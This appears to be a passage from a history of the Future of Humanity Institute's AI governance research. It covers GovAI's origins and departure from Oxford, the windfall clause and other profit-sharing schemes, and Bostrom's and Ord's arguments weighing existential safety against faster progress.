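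The plan does well on AI safety, and the evaluators would improve technical understanding. Amodei also gave weight to expeditious progress, rejecting a general pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of the roughly three-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in December 2026, so a company has good reason to want the same rule for its rivals. None of the plan's five elements addresses how AI's benefits are distributed or how digital minds are treated.

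Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but considered even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The desiderata paper does not answer Karpf's question. It calls for "some agency" with wisdom and technical understanding to govern the transition, but does not specify which.

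Bostrom's 2025 proposal is strongest on continuity. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, could buy shares. Existing property law would protect the investors, and the host government would promise not to nationalize any of the companies. In the race model's terms, shared ownership lowers enmity, because a country that owns part of a rival's project loses less if the rival wins.

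Bostrom compared this with an AGI project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he put world stock ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and the nationalized project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He admitted that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, but thought the realistic alternatives would give them even less.

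Control might be much more concentrated than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000 each. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Who holds those votes matters more in a rapid transition, because he expected regulation to be too slow and much to depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions.

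Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* puts conditional stabilization first. It recommends an international project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that many governments set up in the 1960s. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and safeguards to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. These two aims match the two sides of the surveillance problem, since a monopoly could end the race but people might be tempted to seize it. Bostrom objects to international projects on practical grounds, because governments might take years to agree on one, the organization would be untested, and staff from nearly 200 countries would make secrets hard to keep.

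Bostrom's model defers the question of how digital minds should fit into society. He designed it for the period before full superintelligence, and hoped that decision-makers would afterwards have superintelligent advisers to help them. For mind crime, at least, that may be too late, because he and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that it could begin during ordinary training, well before AI reached human level.

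## Why did the AI governance group grow, and why did it leave Oxford?

By the end of 2016, Dafoe and Flynn, Bostrom's co-authors on the desiderata paper, had started their own group, the Global Politics of AI Research Group. Dafoe was then an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied the causes of war and peace. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed the group among its own work for the year and reported that it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. The group grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021.

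### From Yale to Oxford

FHI had decided to focus more on AI strategy in 2017 and was looking for an international relations specialist from a leading American university. The reason, Sandberg explains, was that even if researchers solved the technical problem of AI safety, getting developers to build and use AI safely would be a separate problem.

The money came largely from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. It recommended $299,320 for Yale, which covered two research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's costs while he worked in Oxford. It later recommended £323,646 for Oxford to continue the work. FHI announced the Governance of AI Program in its update for the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. By August 2018 the group had taken the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its founding date depends on which of these steps counts as the founding.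 GovAI gave the date as 2018 when it announced its departure, but on its website in 2026 it says it was founded at Yale in 2016.

GovAI's core stayed small. It reported seven core researchers for 2019 and nine for 2020, while its affiliates and collaborators rose from 16 to 21. Most of the affiliates had jobs elsewhere, so the network could grow without Oxford having to create posts. The first fellowship, in summer 2019, attracted more than 250 applications and took five people.

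### Turning macrostrategy into social science

In a talk in Boston in 2017, Dafoe explained how someone with FHI's priorities might end up studying politics. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most battle deaths. If the pattern extends to wars that have never happened, most of the expected harm comes from those that would kill a billion people or more. Extinction would be worse still, because it would also prevent all future lives.

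He then suggested that making AI safe might not be very hard if developers have time to test a finished system before releasing it, but might be almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends heavily on whether developers have the time and incentive to test, which is the kind of question political scientists and economists already study.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) developed this into a research agenda of about fifty pages. He distinguished AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He named four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian rule made durable by surveillance and autonomous weapons, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition so fierce that everyone has to sacrifice what they value to keep up.

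Dafoe compared the field's three parts to the work needed to plan a new city. The **technical landscape** corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel, **AI politics** to understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in one another's way, and **ideal governance** to working out what a good city would look like.

The technical part covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and what it would take to make it safe. Dafoe wanted forecasters to pick targets that developers are very likely to reach if an important advance is near and very unlikely to reach otherwise. The odds of reaching a target soon should also be fairly even, since forecasters learn little when a one-in-a-hundred event fails to happen.

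Under politics, Dafoe took claims from FHI's earlier work and asked how anyone could check them. The FHI race model implies that close races are the most dangerous. He called this plausible but asked whether it was robust, and cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. He also described four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also verify compliance and authorize sanctions, and a third would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on developing strategically important AI. He expected agreement to be difficult because compliance is hard to define and verify, and a country that cheated might gain a lot.

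Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of both his agenda and the field. He saw a tension there between security and autonomy, much like the conflict between stabilization and liberty in the desiderata paper. His list of that paper's desiderata left out mind crime prevention and population policy, the two about digital minds.

The agenda made macrostrategy much easier to work on because it included questions researchers could answer with evidence, such as whether companies patent their AI research or how governments took control of earlier strategic technologies. Nobody has data on whether superintelligence will produce a singleton, and even many answers to the smaller questions may not settle that larger one. Dafoe deliberately did not rank his questions, because he thought the field needed a wide range of work and that people should choose according to their skills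 and interests.

### China's AI strategy

Jeffrey Ding's study of China was an early example. In July 2017, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared the plan with earlier Chinese science and technology plans and assessed the country's position on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, algorithms and the private AI sector. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he translated Chinese policy documents himself and collected statistics on China's capabilities.

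Ding found that China was trying to catch up in hardware and had a large but closed stock of data. Its research on algorithms was good but not yet fundamentally innovative. He combined measures of the four drivers into an AI Potential Index, which could be applied to any country. He also found that economic benefits helped drive the plan and that China was beginning to engage with AI ethics and safety. Sandberg credits the report with debunking several widespread misconceptions about competition between the United States and China.

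An index of this kind depends on its components, and its average may overstate the strength of a country with plenty of data but few advanced chips. Ding later turned his attention to how inventions spread through an economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that debates about China focus too much on its ability to invent and too little on its ability to spread inventions, where he thinks it lags. In 2019 he testified to the US Congress on AI in China, and his newsletter of translations had more than 6,000 subscribers.

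### What Americans thought about AI

Dafoe's agenda gave a historical reason for studying public opinion. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the Sputnik satellite launched in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was not very important. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months the government had reorganized its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. A sudden advance in AI might have a similar effect.

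Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 through the polling company YouGov and published the results in January 2019. They aimed for breadth over depth, asking about automation at work, international cooperation, the importance of various risks, and whom people trusted to develop and regulate AI. GovAI reported that an overwhelming majority of Americans thought AI should be carefully managed.

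That majority is of limited use to legislators, because Zhang found in a follow-up report that people did not agree on how to regulate facial recognition by the police, social media algorithms, or autonomous weapons. GovAI later surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and compared their views with the public's. Neither survey could show how people would react to an actual shock. Dafoe had suggested studying such reactions by asking people about detailed scenarios and by looking at groups who had already lost jobs or come under new forms of surveillance.

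### Lessons from nuclear weapons

The strongest of Dafoe's four international bodies had a precedent in the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. The plan would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. For example, a government can back such a plan because it expects a rival to refuse.

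In 2022, GovAI also published Toby Ord's study of the development of the atomic bomb, apparently the paper he had drafted under the SAIRC grant. Jade Leung's doctoral thesis covered a wider set of cases, tracing how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography changed hands as each matured. Such historical work provides some evidence on the agenda's questions, but from very few cases. AI also differs from the bomb in that private companies lead its development.

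### How much did it influence policy?

British universities submit "impact case studies" to a national assessment that helps determine their public funding. For the 2021 round, the University of Oxford submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, which covers FHI's work up to the end of 2020. The university wrote it to earn credit, so its claims need checking against the evidence behind them.

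| Claimed influence | Evidence offered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI | Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony, with paragraph numbers from the committee's report | He testified in 2016, before the governance programme existed |
| A House of Lords committee recommended more PhD funding, and grants conditional on awareness of misuse | Bostrom's testimony and written evidence from FHI | The recommendations came after the evidence, but other witnesses may have wanted the same |
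| An all-party parliamentary group recommended more attention to AI policy abroad | The group quoted Dafoe | The group has no official power, and the point was uncontroversial |
| OpenAI agreed to adopt several recommendations on making developers' claims verifiable | A statement by OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers led the report |
| Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority | Its chief executive named *Superintelligence* as one reason | This was Bostrom's doing, and Open Philanthropy was FHI's main funder |

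Some details in the case study are unreliable. It dates Cotton-Barratt's testimony to 24 March 2016, but FHI's review for that year says he gave evidence in April and May. It also credits the OpenAI report partly to "researchers at FHI led by Miles Brundage", but its own staff list shows that Brundage left in August 2018, and the report came out in April 2020. GovAI counted three of its researchers and six affiliates among the report's 59 authors.

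The parliamentary reports and OpenAI's statement come closest to independent confirmation. They can show that outsiders listened to FHI and sometimes used what they heard, but not that any decision would have been different without it, and the case study names no law or regulation that FHI changed. The case study's best-supported claim is about philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to AI risk since 2015, and said in a testimonial that Bostrom's work fed directly into its decisions. GovAI's 2021 annual report gives a similar example, a $15 million foundation for research on cooperation that grew out of a paper by Dafoe and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere.

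### Two explanations for leaving

Sandberg writes that the group left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration, which froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. But GovAI said at the time that it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold it alongside his Oxford post. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on that post, so it chose to become an independent non-profit.

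The two accounts are compatible. GovAI also said it had already considered setting up a non-profit because of the "much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. After the move, it reported more freedom in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. The group left when it did because of DeepMind's offer, and the bureaucracy explains why it did not try harder to stay. If the faculty had made hiring easy, it might have found another professor to direct the centre.

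According to the first announcement, Dafoe would remain as co-leader. When GovAI relaunched later in 2021, Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group since Yale, was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. GovAI raised $3.8 million that year. Garfinkel is now executive director, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. Dafoe is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind and a member of GovAI's board, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*.

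One reader of the announcement objected that an employee of DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, would help lead research on whether governments should regulate such companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that it did not want a majority of its board to come from industry. It also said it took no money from private companies. These measures guard against bias in particular decisions better than in the choice of research topics, where bias would be harder to notice.

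### What GovAI does now, and what FHI lost

GovAI now calls itself a think tank and has offices in Washington and London. More than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships, up from five in 2019. Its former fellows and staff have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, and in several American government departments. If the group has changed policy, it has probably done so more through these people than through any one paper, though working in government doesn't prove that they influenced policy there.

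Most of the group's research concerns what general-purpose AI means for security and the economy. It covers corporate risk management, regulation of the most advanced systems, the labour market, competition between the United States and China, military and government use of AI, and threats such as cyberattacks. Much of this comes directly from the politics part of Dafoe's agenda. The technical part continues in work on forecasting and technical tools for governance.

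GovAI's list has no category for ideal governance. The closest is "frontier research", which includes "currently speculative ideas and issues" that policymakers might one day face. The list does not mention digital minds, durable totalitarianism or the slow loss of values through competition. Some narrowing of focus was reasonable, since GovAI had noted in 2021 that policymakers were increasingly seeking to regulate AI. Dafoe had also argued that institutions built while the stakes are low could carry good principles into the future, though someone still has to work out what those principles are.

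When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel still headed FHI's own AI governance team, Ord sat on GovAI's advisory board, and the two organizations shared a building. According to Sandberg, FHI had always meant to develop neglected subjects and then let them become independent, and by that standard the departure was a success. But FHI had lost Dafoe, its main senior figure in the social sciences, and the hiring freeze kept it from rebuilding the team. The most speculative questions stayed with FHI, which in its last years started a programme on digital minds under Robert Long, while Sandberg expanded his research on the limits of what future civilizations could achieve.

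## How could the gains from advanced AI be shared?

While GovAI was still part of FHI, its researchers developed the windfall clause, a commitment an AI company makes in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with first proposing the idea. It is one way to pursue the desiderata paper's goals of universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity. GovAI published it as a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), and then as a full report of the same name by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020).

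*The Windfall Clause* was written to prepare for a future in which AI does most of the work and a few companies collect most of the income. It describes this future as unlikely but possible, and expresses only limited confidence that firms ought to adopt the clause.

### What a firm would owe

The clause compares a firm's annual profit with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A windfall begins at about 1% of GWP, which in 2017 would have been $810 billion. The firm then pays at marginal rates, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered this schedule as an illustration:

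| Annual profit before tax, as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco was in the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third. The small payments in the second band would get a firm used to complying and later help show a court that it had meant the promise seriously.

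In the paper's worked example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it pays $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. That would transform global charity, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year, too little to replace lost wages.

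### The legal case and the motives for signing

Directors of an American company must act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgement and accept that charity can benefit a company through goodwill, but they require gifts to be "reasonable". Their guide is the tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, the court approved a museum gift for which the parties' estimates ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

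O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. Paying that much would have been absurd for a company worth about $100 million, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them because nobody knew how valuable they would become.

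To estimate the expected cost, they supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they got $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 instead and gives about $1.1 billion, which a leading technology company could still afford.

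The odds and timing of a windfall matter much more. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $200 billion, and directors would struggle to defend that as ordinary giving. O'Keefe and colleagues considered the project urgent because a firm that can see a windfall coming has less reason to sign. Once a firm had signed, its shareholders would probably have only three years to sue, and a court would be reluctant to cancel a charity's contractual rights.

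A firm might sign to please customers, employees and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also found a precedent from 1946, when a company that feared nationalization after making huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

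Signing might also make a race between developers safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to FHI's race model. If the winner must give part of the prize to causes its rivals also value, losing is less bad for them, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the earlier example of two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes that they value at 80% of their own success, the chance falls to 46% by the model's formula. A pledge of 10%, roughly what the illustrative schedule takes from a firm earning 2% of GWP, lowers it only to 67%.

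Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain by signing the clause, especially when the race is dangerous, and seldom want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which also deals with the worry that investors would move their money to firms that hadn't signed. To address the same worry, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that firms pay the charity in shares and offer new investors a prior claim on profits.

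### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues left open who should distribute the money. They wanted a distributor that spends effectively, answers for its decisions, seems legitimate to the public and is acceptable to the firms, and they sketched three possibilities. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts choose the projects that do most for human welfare, and would bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary, which leaves out any digital minds with a claim on resources. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

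Who controls the donated money matters for safety as well as fairness. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique from 2023, warns that in practice the company's managers might control it. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm, and the clause requires the firm to give away half its profits. The clause would cut the executive's own share of the profits from 10% to 5%, but the executive would also direct the 50% that goes to charity. People with strong political views might prefer that arrangement, and might race harder to stop a rival from getting it.

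The critique's remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance. The three sketches partly achieve this because each gives outsiders control of the money. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested giving firms some influence over spending to win their support, which would bring back part of the problem.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had moved from FHI to DeepMind, wrote a critique of the Windfall Clause in 2020, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits, which might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the drafters had spent $10 million on the contract, the firm could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubted that the spending ratio in any court case had been far above a thousand to one.

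The illustrative schedule never takes more than half of a firm's profit, so $10 trillion is too high, but $2 trillion would leave much the same problem. One commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, and that the evidence and the judge eventually matter more. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. They admitted that the rule of law might not survive such a concentration of power, and that no contract could fix that.

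*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that English law might make a breach cheaper than compliance. English courts award damages only for losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties made the contract, and a judge might dismiss a windfall as "remote speculation". Courts also won't order a firm to carry out a promise that is purely a gift. A firm close to a windfall could therefore either comply and certainly pay about 10% of its profits, or breach and possibly pay that much or less, plus legal fees. The problem is probably worst when the breach comes before the windfall, because afterwards the sum owed can be calculated. The post recommends paying in a special class of shares, since a court is more likely to order a firm to hand over something unique.

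### Could the profits be moved or hidden?

O'Keefe and colleagues had answers to several ways a company might try to evade the clause. The clause could cover the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earned them, so moving money to a subsidiary wouldn't help. The company couldn't lawfully pay the money to its shareholders as dividends, because it would already owe that money to somebody else. Selling the AI to a firm not bound by the clause wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit.

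That last answer assumes the seller waits until everyone knows what the technology is worth. A firm could sell earlier, for a price that falls in the 0% or 1% band, and an English court wouldn't undo a sale to a buyer acting in good faith. *England & Wales & Windfalls* says that the duty to perform contracts in good faith, another of O'Keefe and colleagues' safeguards, may also be harder to enforce in English courts.

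A firm could also keep its profit low by spending everything on data centres and research, and so dominate an industry without owing anything. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized this incentive and thought a clause based on market value was promising, because managers can't easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. But under such a clause, a firm might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

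### Is it a substitute for tax?

O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxation has important advantages, since elected governments set it and can compel payment. But they defended the clause as more achievable in the near term because it needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority. Its benefits could also reach people abroad, whereas a tax would mostly benefit the already rich countries where AI companies are based. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents the clause as a middle way, given concern that ordinary taxes might not cope with monopoly profits.

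"The Windfall Clause" said that the clause was not meant to replace taxes. Yet one reason it gave firms to sign was that governments might then be less likely to tax them excessively. The clause would therefore appeal most to firms where it most weakened the case for a tax.

Because the clause counts profit before tax, a firm's tax and its obligation under the clause could together exceed its marginal profit, as they would at rates of 60% and 50%. In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested relieving firms of the obligation if the combined burden became unreasonable.

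### Is money what matters?

Firms that signed the clause would share their profits but keep control of the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged this and largely avoided the question of who should be in charge. Even if a firm paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes.

Bostrom's open global investment model comes closer to an answer, because investors would get votes along with profits. If several companies took part, competition would lower prices and so pass some of the gains to customers. Governments everywhere could also tax investors' returns. Bostrom suggested that a single country might own up to about 20% of a company. Placing data centres in several countries would make it harder for the host government to seize the company, and would give other governments something to seize in return if the host broke its promises.

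People too poor to invest would get little directly. Bostrom responds that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf, but under the model, no one would have to.

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. China restricts foreign investment, and even the United States may be unable to promise credibly that it will never nationalize an AI company. Bostrom replied that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But a government would be much more tempted to seize a company with superhuman AI than to default on its bonds. The writer Wei Dai objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for having increased existential risk. Bostrom thought it might be wrong to punish people financially for following existing incentives, and preferred moral criticism, though he accepted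 that taxes could rise. He described the model as "basically the status quo" and said he was not highly convinced of it.

### Later funds and proposals

The Windfall Trust is now the name of an organization that wants to set up such a fund. The Future of Life Institute describes the trust's aim as a fund that belongs to all humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. Writing for the organization, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* describes the trust's collection of policy ideas, which includes worker retraining.

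Others have looked for funding that doesn't depend on a windfall. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on electricity used by large AI data centres. At $5, a one-gigawatt site running all year would pay about $44 million. That is enough to set a precedent and start a public ledger, but not to support a population.

The American debate in 2026 has been about owning shares. In April OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI and other companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a voluntary plan, associated with OpenAI and President Trump, in which AI companies would donate perhaps 1% to 5% of their equity to start the fund. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting 5% from each leading company (Moon 2026, *OpenAI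 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a...*). Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' new AI bill would pay Americans $1,000 a year* covers a proposal from Congress and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested some version of "universal basic capital" may be necessary. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* defines the term as the government giving people assets of their own, whereas a sovereign wealth fund owns the assets and pays people the income.

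A donated stake avoids one weakness of the windfall clause, because the company gives up the stake now, before it has trillions of dollars to protect. But the plan covers only Americans, and Futurism objected that it would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition, and help with their struggle to make a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues listed lower political risk as a legitimate reason to sign their clause, so a selfish motive doesn't make a scheme worthless, though it does give the public a reason to ask what the companies expect in return.

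### What AI companies have done

No AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. Valenti writes that the idea has "mostly sat on the shelf".

From 2019, OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and gave anything above that to its non-profit parent. Altman argued in 2025 that a cap made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. That October, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right resembles a windfall clause, but it depends on the share price and benefits only one foundation. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation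 lists windfall mechanisms among the ideas worth studying.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). The pledges don't depend on a windfall, but they don't cover other shareholders' profits. The founders can also give away the equity without losing power, because a single share held through their joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, though a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

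| Mechanism | Who benefits | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Potentially everyone | A distributor not yet chosen | Contract law |
| Global windfall fund | Everyone, equally | Trustees | Trust law, once somebody pays in |
| Tax on AI profits | Mainly the taxing country's citizens | Its government | The state |
| American public wealth fund | American citizens | The government or the fund's managers | Ownership of shares, once companies donate them |
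| Open global investment | Shareholders, customers and taxpayers | Directors and voting shareholders, under government rules | Property law and the host government's promises |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | The non-profit's causes | The non-profit's board | OpenAI's own legal structure, which it changed |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Causes the founders support | The founders | Mainly reputation, unless they have signed binding agreements |

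The schemes that states can enforce most easily mainly benefit their own citizens. A windfall clause could benefit people in other countries, such as the girl in Azerbaijan mentioned in the desiderata paper, but only if a company signed it while the promise still seemed likely to cost little.

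## Which matters more, a safer future or a faster one?

The windfall clause would share out the gains from AI, but someone still has to decide how much risk is worth taking to get them sooner. FHI researchers treated this as a case of the broader choice between making a good future more likely and making it arrive earlier. They started from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he published two years before founding the institute.

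### The cost of delay

Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilization could use to support worthwhile lives. To estimate the loss, Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time, so each century of delay in using that energy would lose about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubted that anyone could live in a computer, he made a second estimate that counted only biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, the loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

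Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour speed above everything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing all of it is as bad, on average, as losing 10 million years for certain. One percentage point less existential risk is therefore worth more than 10 million years of delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use that phrase for the loss from never settling space at all.

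The argument requires that future lives be worth living and that a life count equally no matter when it is lived or how many other people exist. Bostrom allowed timing and population size to matter somewhat, as with a mild preference for earlier benefits. The argument also requires that creating a happy person is good in itself, and that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value, even if their action changes the odds only slightly.

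The conclusion changes without the premise about creating people. On a "person-affecting" view, our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad because it harms them. If nobody alive today will live to see space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people (the population in 2003). Bostrom put that loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty and disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive now will live enormously long and rich lives, they have a great deal to gain from speed as well as safety, because they could otherwise die of old age first.

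### The future as the area under a curve

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* develops a more general way to compare such choices. It plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. For a classical utilitarian, that value is the total happiness at that moment minus the suffering. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the future's length, T, multiplied by the curve's average height, v_avg. The curve's height is v₀ today and v_end at the end.

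Ord described four simple ways to alter the curve, and compared them with reducing a near-term existential risk.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Added value if the end date is fixed | Added value if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (v_end − v₀) × d | −v₀ × d |
| Speed-up | Everything happens g times as fast | (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/g) × T | −v_avg × (1 − 1/g) × T |
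| Gain | Every moment is better by a fixed amount, a | a × T | Does not apply |
| Enhancement | Every moment is g times as good | (g − 1) × v_avg × T | Does not apply |
| Risk reduction | Survival becomes g times as likely | (g − 1) × v_avg × T | Does not apply |

An advancement of one year replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level, so its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. An enhancement or a reduction in risk affects the value of the whole future.

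As an invented example, suppose that humanity has a million years ahead, soon becomes ten times as valuable as it is today, and stays at that level. Reaching every stage a year early adds nine years' worth of today's value. Now suppose that some action reduces the risk of extinction in the near future from 20% to 19%. Survival becomes 81/80 times as likely, which adds 1.25% of the future's total value, or 125,000 years' worth of today's value. The speed-up formula gives a gain of almost zero in this example, because the value at the end is barely higher than the average.

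Another objection to most improvements is that they would have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought it forward without permanently changing the rate of progress. An enhancement is more likely to last if it affects values that later become locked in. Extinction is permanent by definition, so preventing it clearly has a lasting effect.

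Ord's framework applies only if value can be added up and assigned to particular times. It doesn't fit views that judge history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and it leaves out rights and absolute rules. Within those limits, it supports Bostrom's preference for safety over a general advance in progress. It also shows that an advance could do harm. *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, another paper by Ord, gives the example of a technology so destructive that extinction follows soon after its discovery. Faster progress would bring forward both the discovery and the extinction. Ord concludes that the usual case for progress is weak until we know more about what might end humanity, and suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

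### A ceiling on natural risk

The case for safety also depends on how much risk there is to reduce. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate a ceiling on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is about e^(−14.3), which is less than one in a million, and it is even smaller at higher risks.

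One in a million is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were so high, not the chance that the risk is so high. A less strict test rules out risks that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving this long, which puts the ceiling at 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000.

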